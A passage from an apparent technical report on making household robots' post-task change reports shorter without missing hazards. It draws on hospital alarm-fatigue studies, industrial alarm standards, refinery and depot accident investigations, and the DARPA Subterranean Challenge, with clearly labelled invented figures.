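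The larger model never receives frames that the fast model labels green, so it can't catch hazards the fast model misses there. The fast model's instructions define yellow broadly, to include any robot that holds an object or stands near a stove. But they class a robot in open space as green unless fire, smoke or a spill is visible. A robot that had left an electric burner on and rolled away into open space would therefore count as green. For change reports, a developer would have to base the fast model's rules on the state of the room rather than the robot's movements.

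Suppose, for illustration, that the screen passes 98% of hazards and leaves 40 needless entries in each report. The slower model, the verifier, then passes 90% of the hazards and one in five of the needless entries. If their errors are independent, the resident sees about 88% of hazards (0.98 × 0.90) and 8 needless entries per report. With one hazard in 20 tasks, the verifier removes 32 needless entries per report and a real hazard about once in 200 reports. By the expected-cost rule, the verifier is worth using unless a missed hazard is more than about 6,500 times as bad as a needless entry.

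These figures change if entries marked red skip the verifier. If the screen marks 30% of hazards red and 68% yellow, and the verifier passes 90% of the yellow ones, the resident hears of 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.90, or 91%, of hazards. But if five of the 40 needless entries are also marked red, 12 needless entries reach the resident instead of 8.

Two models that learned from similar pictures may make correlated errors. LabHazVision offers weak evidence of this. Gemini 3 Pro, as judge, rejected 125 pictures that human reviewers had accepted as correct. Chakraborty and colleagues later tested a small Gemma model, which they had trained to detect hazards, on those pictures. It found 35% of the hazardous scenes among them, compared with 51% in the ordinary test set, so pictures that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other. The sample has only 63 hazardous pictures, and both models come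 from Google.

Shared misses do little harm when an entry must pass both stages. If the 2% of hazards that the screen misses are all among the 10% that the verifier misses, the two stages together lose only that 10%, and the resident hears of 90% of hazards instead of 88%. Shared misses matter much more if the developer runs both models on every candidate and lists whatever either one flags. That arrangement would miss 0.2% of hazards (0.02 × 0.10) if the models' errors were independent, but 2% if the verifier missed every hazard that the screen missed.

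False alarms that both models raise are the bigger threat to a screen followed by a verifier. The verifier's one-in-five false-alarm rate might come from a test on ordinary safe scenes, but the screen has already wrongly flagged the 40 entries that reach the verifier. If one model mistakes a reflection for a flame, the other may well do the same. If the verifier passed half of these entries, 20 would reach the resident instead of 8. The verifier's error rates therefore have to be measured on entries that the screen let through.

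## What reduced the alarm load in hospitals and process plants?

For decades, hospitals and process plants have relied on methods such as wider alarm limits, short delays and rules about when an alarm may sound. These are simpler than filtering alarms with a second model, which is a fairly recent idea. Hospitals have more often studied the effects on patients and staff, while plants have gone further in deciding which alarms should exist.

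### Wider default limits

A patient monitor sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit, such as blood oxygen saturation falling below 90%. Hospitals can change the default limits for a whole unit. In a randomised trial reviewed by Paine and colleagues, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%. But patients with the lower limit had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen, perhaps because staff stepped in later.

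The trial could detect this harm because it counted something fairly common among patients recovering from an anaesthetic. Deaths and cardiac arrests that follow a missed alarm are much rarer, so a study that counts only those can easily find none. Six of the eight intervention studies in the review were not true experiments, and five combined several measures, so it is impossible to tell which measure worked.

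One of the combined programmes monitored every patient in a high-risk group, using wide limits and alarm delays. Its monitors gave about four alarms per patient per day, and the hospital reported fewer rescue events and transfers to intensive care. The improvement may have come from monitoring more patients rather than from the low alarm rate, though the low rate probably made it practical to monitor so many.

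Changing default alarm settings may not be enough to relieve staff. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) combined new defaults for cardiac monitors with training for nurses in an intensive care unit. As the title indicates, alarm fatigue did not improve enough.

### Limits for each patient

Nurses can set alarm limits for each patient. A heart rate limit of 120 beats a minute suits most patients, but it would set off the alarm all day for someone whose heart rate settles at 125. On a children's unit, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% reduced nonactionable alarms by up to 43% (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*). In another study in the same review, total alarms rose after nurses set individual limits.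 The review also cites a meta-analysis that found alarm management had only a small overall effect on alarm frequency.

Busy nurses often leave alarm limits unchanged. The medical company Philips therefore developed Alarm Advisor, software that prompts them to reconsider a limit. Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018), in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, tested it in a 56-bed intensive care unit. A window opened on the bedside monitor if a nurse silenced an alarm there and staff had silenced the same alarm five times within 30 minutes, or if the reading had been beyond its limit for more than 20% of that time. The nurse could change the limit or close the window. The software didn't cover the most urgent alarms, such as for an extremely fast heartbeat.

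The researchers counted alarms for two months before the software arrived and two months after nurses had got used to it.

| Alarms per monitored hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medium and high priority | 6.47 | 6.29 | −2.8% |
| The four types studied, together | 3.82 | 3.64 | −4.7% |
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | −9.3% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | −11.8% |
| Oxygen saturation | 1.10 | 1.09 | −0.3% |
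| Arterial pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | −15.9% |

The nurses' impressions improved more than the alarm counts did. The share who said they spent at least a fifth of their time on nonactionable alarms fell from 64% to 42%. The share who had often or sometimes seen an urgent alarm go unanswered in the past four weeks fell from 44% to 25%. But overall, each bed had just one fewer alarm every five or six hours, and 70% of the nurses had rarely or never seen the window. Only half of the nurses answered the first survey and a third answered the second, so the two groups may have differed.

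The patients were also sicker in the second period, which fell in winter, and very sick patients move less, so they may cause fewer false alarms. At least one author is affiliated with Philips, whose staff trained the nurses. Ruppel and colleagues could not tell whether the alarms that disappeared were nonactionable.

They reviewed deaths and resuscitations in both periods and found none linked to alarms. This is only mildly reassuring, because with no such event among 659 patients, the true rate could still be as high as one in 220 (at 95% confidence). If alarm problems seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a study would need about 23,500 patients in each period, 35 times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

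*Improving alarm management to reduce alarm fatigue in critical care* (2025) describes a project that combined staff training with technical adjustments to the monitors. An unsigned blog post about the project, Biomedical Observer's *When Every Beep Is a "Boy Who Cried Wolf"* (2026), reports that total alarms rose by 27.4%, from 119,158 to 151,840, while red technical alarms fell by 61.1%. Technical alarms usually concern the equipment, such as a loose sensor. The post presents the result as a success because the most urgent-sounding needless alarms became rarer. It doesn't give the number of patients or monitored hours, so total alarms may have risen simply because the unit was busier. It also reports no patient outcomes.

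That project also found that the unit had no alarm profile for dying patients receiving comfort care, so their monitors raised the same alarms as the monitors of patients staff were trying to save.

### Short delays and clinical context

Many alarms stop by themselves before anyone could respond. A monitor that waits a few seconds before sounding will skip these if the reading returns to normal during the wait.

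The most quoted estimate of the effect comes from a 2009 study by Matthias Görges and two colleagues, reprinted in his thesis, *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011). An observer spent about nine hours a day in the room of a patient on a ventilator and recorded every alarm, every staff visit and what the staff did. There were 1,214 alarms in 200 hours. Görges called an alarm effective if a qualified person took action related to it within five minutes of its end, ignored if a qualified person was present but took no related action, and ineffective if no qualified person came.

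By this definition, 23% of the alarms were effective, 41% were ignored and 36% were ineffective. Most of the effective ones led to technical work, such as restarting an infusion pump. Pierson (2009) notes in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* that only 5% of all alarms led to action for the patient, such as treating low blood pressure. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds, and a third ended with no staff in the room.

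Görges calculated from the recorded durations that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the ignored and ineffective alarms, and a 19-second delay 67% of them. He also considered having ventilators detect what the nurse was doing and suppress the alarms it caused. Suctioning a patient's airway, washing, turning and mouth care had set off 152 ignored or ineffective ventilator alarms. Combining this suppression with the 19-second delay would have cut the ignored and ineffective alarms from 934 to 274. The delay alone would have left about 308, so the suppression would have removed only about 34 more. Presumably most of the alarms set off by care were short enough for the delay to remove.

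If all 280 effective alarms had been kept, about half of the remaining alarms would have been effective, compared with 23% before. But the delay would also have removed any effective alarm that lasted less than 19 seconds. Alarms also counted as ineffective when nobody came, even if somebody should have, so the alarms that the delay would remove may include missed emergencies.

Nobody used the delay in this study, so the study could not show any harm from it. Pierson asks whether the delay would be safe and suggests that alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing should still sound immediately. In the oxygen trial, a hypothetical 15-second delay applied to the recordings would have removed about as many alarms as the lower limit did, but it would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

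| Measure | Described by | Change in alarms | Safety outcome | Could the study have shown added harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit of 85% instead of 90% | Paine and colleagues | −61% | Episodes of low oxygen, which increased | Yes |
| Heart and breathing limits adjusted by about 15% | Ferreira and colleagues | Up to −43% of nonactionable alarms | Safety reported as not compromised | Unclear, as the review gives no event counts |
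| Alarm Advisor | Ruppel and colleagues | −2.8% | Alarm-related deaths and resuscitations, none found | Only a very large increase |
| 19-second delay | Görges | −67% of ignored and ineffective alarms, calculated | None | No |
| Training and technical adjustments | Biomedical Observer | +27% overall, −61% for red technical alarms | None reported | No |

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies published since 2021 and found no large randomised trials at several hospitals and few studies that measured patient outcomes. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 13 publications and found no proof that bundles of measures work better than single ones.

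Some recent studies measure effects on staff rather than alarm counts. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) tested a low-cost reminder of good alarm practice. Response times fell by about 15% to 23% in the group that used it but did not improve in the comparison group. Response time is a closer proxy for patient outcomes than the number of alarms, but faster responses don't show that patients fared better. *The effect of a clinical approach to ventilator alarm management* (Nasirmoghadas, Salimi Akinabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether the approach affected alarm fatigue among nurses. Alarm fatigue decreased in a before-and-after project with anaesthesia staff, *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025), which recommends that future work also measure patient outcomes.

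### An alarm must require an action

In the unit that Görges studied, each nurse looked after two patients, which meant about 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes. Guidelines for process plants consider that the most one operator can manage. The main difference is that only 23% of the hospital alarms led to any action, while in a well-run plant, in principle, every alarm does.

Under three documents written for refineries, chemical works and power stations, a signal counts as an alarm only if it alerts the operator to an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. A message that a pump has started as planned may go into a log, but it is not an alarm. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a group of industrial companies, published the first of these documents, the guide EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with the US standard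 ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission with the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014.

Plants apply the definition of an alarm through rationalisation. A team of operators and engineers reviews each alarm and records its cause, what the operator should do, what happens if nobody does it and how long there is to act. They remove any alarm that doesn't call for operator action, and prioritise the remaining alarms by the consequences and the time available. As a rule of thumb, about 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, so that a high-priority alarm stands out.

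ISA-18.2 suggests an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and two at most. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and a plant should spend less than about 1% of its time in one. These targets rest largely on practitioners' experience, not on trials showing that operators begin to fail above these rates. The standard treats them as approximate because the manageable number depends on the process, the displays and the operator's skill.

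### How plants quieten the alarms that remain

A deadband stops an alarm from repeatedly switching on and off. Suppose a tank's high-level alarm sounds at 80% and ripples keep moving the reading between 79.5% and 80.5%. Without a deadband, every ripple sets off a new alarm. A deadband of two percentage points keeps the alarm active until the level falls below 78%, so it sounds only once.

Delays reduce false alarms in process plants as they do in hospitals. Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second, and noise pushes one reading in 100 over the limit. That gives 36 false crossings an hour. If the system waits for three high readings in a row and the errors are independent, a false alarm occurs only about once in 280 hours, and a real alarm comes two seconds late. But if the noise comes from a vibration that lasts ten seconds, consecutive readings will be wrong together and the delay will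 prevent almost no false alarms.

Shelving lets an operator silence one alarm for a limited time, for instance while a technician replaces its faulty sensor. The system keeps a list of shelved alarms and restores each one when its time runs out, so nobody has to remember to turn it back on.

Suppression by plant state hides alarms that do not apply in the plant's current conditions. Low flow through a running pump may mean a blockage, but it is normal when the operator has switched the pump off. The system hides the low-flow alarm while the pump is off and restores it when the pump starts. If the system wrongly registers a running pump as off, it hides the alarm for a real blockage.

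Evidence that these methods prevent accidents is even thinner than the evidence from hospitals. A plant can count its alarms before and after rationalisation, but major accidents are too rare at any one site to compare in the same way. The case for the methods rests mainly on what investigators found after accidents.

### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several of its units. Operators kept one of them running, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Britain's Health and Safety Executive described these events in its 1997 report, *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

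A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system wasn't built for so much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and there would probably have been more on a weekday.

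In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even split equally, that was about 125 alarms each in ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Nearly nine in ten of the alarms on display had high priority, so the priorities were little help and the important warnings were lost among the others.

The alarms were one of several causes. The investigators also criticised displays that gave no overview of the process, an earlier change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. They recommended that operators get no more alarms than they can monitor and that safety-critical alarms look different from the rest. They added that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

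### Buncefield and Texas City: alarms that never sounded

Cutting alarms would not have prevented the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A tank was filling with petrol overnight when its level gauge stuck. Three alarms were supposed to warn of a rising level, but all three relied on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was nearly full, but it didn't work because the staff had not fitted a padlock that held its test lever in the right position. More than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people. The British authorities' report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months.

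In March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled it. The liquid rose to about 48 metres, while a badly calibrated instrument showed less than three metres and a falling level. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report (2007), one high-level alarm had sounded during the night and stayed on, but a second, independent one never sounded. A high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow also failed. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

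The control room at Buncefield would have had an excellent alarm count that night, even with a tank gauge stuck. A plant that judges its alarm system only by how few alarms it raises can't tell a safe night from a broken gauge. Developers who judge a change report by its length run the same risk, because a report can also be short when the robot has missed changes.

### Which measures suit a change report

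None of the hospital or plant measures was designed for a list that arrives once, after a task, and none has been shown to work for change reports. Some can be applied almost unchanged, while others need a substitute.

| Measure | Closest equivalent for a robot | Does it fit one report per task? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed default limits | A different bar for each kind of object and change | Yes |
| Limits for each patient | Settings for each home, for example one with a toddler | Yes |
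| Better electrodes and sensors | Better cameras and maps | Yes, but only phantoms disappear |
| Delay before sounding | A second look from another viewpoint | Only in this altered form |
| Suppression by context or plant state | Leaving out changes that the task was meant to make | Yes, if the robot checks the end state |
| Rationalisation | A required action for each kind of entry | Yes |
| 80/15/5 priorities | Few kinds of entry with high priority | Yes for kinds of entry, not for each report |
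| Deadband | Listing a chair again only if it has moved clearly away from its last reported place | Only across several reports |
| Shelving | Hiding a kind of entry for a week | Only across several reports |
| Alarms per ten minutes | None | No |

Delaying a monitor's alarm works because many false readings are brief. Waiting 19 seconds does little for a robot that has mistaken a reflection on the oven door for a change, because the reflection will still be there. If the robot looks again from the other side of the kitchen, the reflection will have moved or vanished, but a real object will be in the same place. Like the delay on a monitor, a second viewpoint provides a reading with a different error. It would not help with split furniture, since that error is in the map.

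Low flow through a pump that is switched off is expected, so it needs no alarm. A robot's report can likewise omit the changes its task was meant to make. If the robot's job was to wash up, the resident doesn't need to read that six plates are now in the cupboard. But the robot should compare the room with the planned result instead of ignoring every object it handled. It can leave out a pan that is on the drying rack as planned, but it should report a pan on the floor. It should also check that a burner is on during cooking and off afterwards.

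The invented kitchen illustrates how much the two measures could shorten a report. Its average report has 18.5 entries, 9.5 of them phantoms. Suppose a second look removes seven in ten phantoms but also one in 20 real changes. Suppose also that the task was meant to make six of the ten real changes, and that none of those six is hazardous.

| Report | Entries | Hazard recall | Entries per hazard |
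|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.5 | 90% | 411 |
| With a second look | 11.4 | 85.5% | 267 |
| Without intended changes | 13.1 | 90% | 291 |
| With both | 6.3 | 85.5% | 147 |

In this example, leaving out intended changes removes no hazards from the reports, while the second look removes one in 20 of those the robot had found. Like the oxygen limit, the second look needs a test that counts the real problems missed as well as the drop in alarms.

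Rationalisation may be the most useful practice to borrow, because it deals with trivial changes. A plant has a fixed list of alarms, but nobody can list everything that might change in a home, so a developer would have to work through kinds of change rather than individual changes. A few invented examples show what the result might look like.

| Change found after the task | What the reader should do | If nobody does it | Time available | Result |
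|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner on, nobody cooking | Turn it off | Fire | Minutes | High priority |
| Knife within a child's reach | Put it away | Serious cut | Until the child comes in | High priority |
| Fridge door ajar | Close it | Spoiled food | Hours | Low priority |
| Cup moved along the worktop | Nothing | Nothing | – | Log only |

The 80/15/5 split can guide such a table but not an individual report. If one task in 20 leaves a hazard, most reports should contain no high-priority entry, and a program that marked the top 5% of every list as high priority would raise false alarms in most reports.

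A robot could adjust its reports to each home much as Alarm Advisor does for alarms. If a resident had dismissed "chair moved" five times, the robot could ask whether to stop listing it. As with shelving, the setting should expire, and it should cover only that kind of entry, so that a chair pushed against a heater still appears. As with Alarm Advisor, the robot should not offer to stop listing the most urgent entries.

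A target per ten minutes doesn't suit robot change reports, because the entries arrive together and the resident chooses when to read them. By the plant definition, every report with more than ten entries would be a flood, although a person can read 18 lines in a minute or two. A report in which one cause produces many entries is similar to a flood, though. If the robot's estimate of its own position is off by ten centimetres, everything in the room seems to have moved. One line about the unreliable scan would be more useful than 50 about furniture, and the robot could scan again before sending anything.

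Buncefield suggests that change reports also need a safeguard against failed sensors, which filtering can't provide. A robot with a dirty lens or a failed scan may produce an empty report, which looks the same as a report that nothing changed. The report should therefore state how much of the room the robot managed to compare, and someone should occasionally move a known object and check that it appears in the report. A second check on the stove is more useful if it doesn't rely on the same camera, just as a fourth alarm on Buncefield's stuck gauge would have added nothing. The second check could use a temperature sensor or the stove's own on/off signal.

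The Milford Haven investigators' last recommendation applies to the lit burner. If a robot can turn the burner off safely, it should do so and then report it, so that preventing a fire doesn't depend on somebody reading the list.

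## How long should the report be, and what should interrupt the user?

A robot may be able to turn off a burner, but it may not know whether a knife is in the wrong place or whose medicine is on the table. For hazards like these it needs a person, and two things have to go right. The report has to list the hazard, and somebody has to act on it:

P(dealt with) = P(listed) × P(acted on, if listed)

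The first factor is hazard recall and the second is the follow-up rate. An invented comparison shows how much the second can matter.

| Invented report | Hazard recall | Follow-up rate | Hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 entries | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 8 entries | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Out of 100 hazards, the long report omits 2 and its readers neglect 49 of those it lists, while the short report omits 10 and its readers neglect 9. The long report would still score higher on a test that measured only recall.

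The long report is better if its readers follow up more than 83% of the hazards it lists (0.81/0.98), which might be realistic for a paid operator who has to tick off every line. It is also better if the short report leaves out too much. With a follow-up rate of 90%, the short report falls behind once its recall drops below 54%. The better length may also depend on the kind of hazard, since readers might notice "burner on" in a list of 40 but miss "bottle moved".

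### Measuring follow-up at home

Developers can measure recall in a laboratory, but they need real households to measure the follow-up rate. A developer could stage the same harmless stand-in for a hazard in many homes, randomly assign each household a long or a short report, and record whether anyone deals with the hazard in time. About 20 staged hazards per report length would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in follow-up from 90% to 50%. For the same chance of detecting a drop from 90% to the break-even rate of 83%, the developer would need about 370 per report length.

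Opening the report should not count as acting on it. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites research showing that control room operators tend to acknowledge on-and-off alarms before finding out where the problem is. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, recommends that researchers report acknowledgement, bedside assessment and the resulting treatment. For a change report, the equivalents would be opening the list, looking at the object and removing the hazard.

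*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* also supports the hospital evidence that follow-up falls as alarms increase. It compared two groups of 15 people providing simulated care. The group whose alarm limits were adjusted to the patient got fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across all 30 people, higher perceived workload went with a lower response rate (correlation −0.54), though this may mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

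### Searching underground with a limited number of reports

The Subterranean Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2021, is the closest thing to a field test of the model. Teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground stations to find objects such as backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors. A human supervisor at the entrance received the robots' detections and decided which to submit. A submission scored a point if it named the right type of object and placed it within five metres. The robots searched for known objects rather than comparing two scans, so the contest is better evidence about screening a list than about detecting changes.

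DARPA's *SubT* page says each team had a fixed number of reports "to discourage false positives". *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit as 40 reports for 20 hidden objects in the early rounds and 45 reports for 40 objects in the final prize run. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) notes that even 40 reports for 20 objects ruled out brute force. *NeBula* (Team CoSTAR, 2021) describes a "reporting budget" of 25 reports for 20 objects, so the rules may have differed between events.

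The teams' false detections show what the supervisors had to sort through.

| Team and run | Detections that reached the supervisor | What the supervisor submitted |
|---|---|---|
| CoSTAR, preliminary run | 9 real objects, 48 false | 8 real, 0 false |
| CoSTAR, final prize run | 4 real objects, 48 false | 4 real, 0 false |
| MARBLE, final prize run | 21 visual entries, 10 of them false | 34 reports of all kinds: 18 scored, 11 too far off, 5 false |
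| CSIRO Data61, first run of an earlier round | 13.3 detections a minute | Not given |

The CoSTAR rows come from *Early Recall, Late Precision* (Lei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and cover only objects visible to the cameras of three robots. The MARBLE row comes from *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), which gives four false submissions in its text but five in its full list. Five of the 11 correct visual entries repeated objects the team had already scored.

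MARBLE's results fit the model well. Its robots came near 25 objects. Information about 22 of them (88%, "listed") reached the supervisor as entries or video. The team reported 19, which is 86% of those listed ("acted on") and 76% of all 25. The supervisor overlooked the other three because of workload. One was an air vent that a robot reported about seven minutes before the end, and the team also blames its interface, which did not make the new entry noticeable.

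CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, missed some objects because of too many false detections and another because its detection thresholds were too high. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) says the team's robots detected two objects in the tunnel round that the operator never reported, because there were so many false detections. In the next round, 13.3 detections a minute overwhelmed the operator, so the team raised the thresholds until only five to seven arrived each minute. In a later trial in a cave, the robots missed an object because the thresholds were too high.

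For the final, the team kept a low threshold on the robots and shortened the list by having them track each detected object through space, so that repeated sightings produced fewer entries. The team tied for the top score, with 23 of 40 objects. The other team with 23, which won, also relied on a person to screen detections. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes a supervisor who could accept, reject or reclassify each detection.

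### Shortening the list step by step

Lei and colleagues describe a similar approach as "early recall, late precision". The robots begin with a generous set of detections, and later steps remove false ones. In the final prize run, the first step left 479 false objects. The robots then merged repeated sightings and favoured objects seen more than once, which left 113. The base station merged reports from different robots, which left 48. All four real objects remained after every step. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) lists human cognitive load among the limits on this design, along with mission time and network bandwidth.

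At 7.5 seconds each, reviewing every image detection from a one-hour run would have taken the operator 16 hours, but reviewing the final list took six and a half minutes. At the same speed, a resident would need five minutes for the invented 40-entry report and one minute for the 8-entry report.

A household robot could shorten its report in four steps:

1. Merge entries about the same object.
2. Leave out changes that the task required, after checking that each one ended safely.
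3. Rank the remaining entries by expected harm.
4. Send each entry to an immediate alert, a short list or a searchable log.

Suppose merging reduces the 40 entries to 31, and leaving out intended changes reduces them to 25. If the robot does both correctly, recall stays at 98%. Only the last cut, from 25 entries to 8, lowers recall to 90%. A developer should therefore shorten the report as much as possible in the first two steps.

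Merging reports can also combine separate objects. CoSTAR's software merged reports of the same type of object within a set distance, and Lei and colleagues warn that it could merge objects on different floors. In a kitchen, it could list two knives lying side by side as one. The resident would put one away and leave the other, so the entry should give the number of objects.

CoSTAR ranked entries by multiplying the detector's confidence by scores for colour and size, and marked down objects with few sightings. This puts the entries most likely to be real first, which suits a contest where every object is worth one point. A report for a home needs to rank entries by expected harm, which is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the harm it would do.

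### What deserves an interruption

Whether an entry belongs on the list depends on its expected harm, but an interruption also requires urgency. Even if a carton of milk left out is certain to spoil, the resident can read about it an hour later. The robot should interrupt only if waiting would add more expected harm than the interruption would cause.

In the next table, each line on the list has a penalty of 1, as in the fixed-cost threshold rule, and each interruption has a penalty of 20. A log entry has a penalty of almost zero because nobody has to read it. All the figures are invented, and the chances and harms for the bottle, knife and cushion come from the earlier example.

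| Candidate | Chance of hazard | Harm if nobody acts | Expected harm | Part of it due to waiting | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner on, nobody cooking | 30% | 5,000 | 1,500 | 750 | Alert |
| Medicine bottle moved | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | List |
| Faint glow on the hob | 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 2.5 | List, unless a second look settles it |
| Knife moved | 0.6% | 500 | 3 | 0.3 | List |
| Cushion moved | 0.48% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Log |

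The burner and the glow could lead to the same fire, but the evidence for the glow is too weak to justify an alert.

With a single threshold, the developer has to choose between the 40-entry report and the 8-entry one. Separate thresholds allow the log to keep all 40 entries while the resident receives a list of eight, with an even stricter threshold for alerts. But developers should not rely on the log to make up for a poor list. In the invented example, 8% of hazards appear only in the log. If the resident opens the log after one task in ten and acts on half of the hazards there, the log adds only 0.4 percentage points to the 81%.

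A log is more useful when somebody has a reason to search it, such as a missing bottle of pills. In the last minutes of MARBLE's final run, the supervisor searched stored images and found a helmet that the robots had failed to report, which earned the team its 18th point. But the supervisor was too busy to review stored images of another helmet and a vent. *From perception to response* describes a similar trade-off in hospitals, where replacing alarms with regular trend reviews reduced interruptions but left nurses responsible for the reviews.

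### Do graded alarms help?

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested tiered alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants did a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for signs of a signal. An automated monitor showed them how likely a signal was, instead of only sounding or staying silent. The experiments showed that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to their mental load.

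Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), had 44 students do sums while checking 100 containers from an imaginary chemical plant, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with only the alert to go on. Each of the three alarm systems gave 68 alerts, but two graded them by likelihood.

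| System | Alert | Number | Share that were true | Number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with graded alerts answered every red alert and skipped most of the yellow ones, so they made fewer needless repairs, but they did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. In the three-level system, about six of the 34 yellow alerts were true, yet the students answered only one yellow alert. The points system encouraged this because a missed fault and a needless repair carried the same penalty. In a home where a miss is far worse, ignoring most bottom-tier alerts would be a mistake, so a tier that residents will ignore should contain only changes that are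 safe to ignore.

Other studies find that grading improves people's choices. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, concluded that people given likelihood information may answer fewer alarms overall but are more likely to answer the true ones. The advantage was clearest when workload was high. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study in which graded warnings led to fewer inappropriate reactions and more trust than all-or-nothing ones, although the drivers were distracted and the only hazard was a braking car ahead.

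The best evidence against adding tiers comes from the same line of laboratory work. *Do we really need more stages?* compared graded alarms with two single-level alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. The high-threshold alarm missed more events by itself, but people using it missed the fewest events of any group. It sounded less often, and people acted on a larger share of its alarms, as in the invented 8-entry report. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of student pilots, three levels of alert were no better than two.

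These results favour a change report with a strict threshold for whatever reaches the resident, and few levels above that threshold. They aren't a reason to avoid keeping a log, because a log doesn't require the reader's attention.

Pictures may help as much as tiers. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey note in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* that giving people information to check an alarm has been found to counter the cry-wolf effect. This supports adding before-and-after pictures to the entries. A picture can also make up for a wrong label. The vent report that MARBLE's supervisor overlooked had labelled a bucket as a vent, but the real vent was plainly visible above it in the picture.

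### A fixed alarm budget

An alarm budget limits how many entries a reader may receive per task or per day. It makes a developer rank entries, and it protects the reader from a detector that performs badly in a new home. Lei and colleagues distinguish the limit on how many detections an operator can review from the limit on how many the team may submit. Only the first applies to a resident who gets the report directly.

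In the Subterranean Challenge, the limit seems to have worked by making supervisors cautious, at least for MARBLE, which used 34 of its 45 reports. DARPA could also set a sensible limit because it knew how many objects it had hidden, whereas nobody knows in advance how many hazards a task will leave in a kitchen.

How a developer divides the budget among hazards determines which ones go unreported. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms that might get worse after treatment. When each symptom had its own 10% alarm rate, 35.7% of treatments triggered at least one alarm. The researchers tried two ways to reduce that figure to 10%. Giving each symptom an equal share of the alarms made them more reliable but caught fewer cases. Applying one risk threshold to all nine symptoms produced no alarms for anxiety and nausea, which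 worsened least often. Similarly, a household robot that ranked entries only by probability could fill its list with open cupboards and leave out a burner that was on.

The main objection to a budget is that hazards can cluster, so the report can omit some of them when the household most needs it. Suppose 100 tasks leave 20 hazards, 12 of them from a single task that goes badly wrong. With a limit of eight entries per report, even perfect ranking would omit four of those 12.

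The usual reply is to let severe hazards exceed the limit. The eight-line limit would then apply only to moderate entries, and the report would list every lit burner or gas leak. It should also state how many entries it has moved to the log, so that the user knows the list is incomplete. But reports could still grow too long if developers class too many entries as severe, the same failure that plant alarm priorities are meant to prevent. Developers can guard against this by tracking how often reports exceed the limit. If only one task in 20 leaves any hazard but one report in three exceeds the limit, the severity rules need work.

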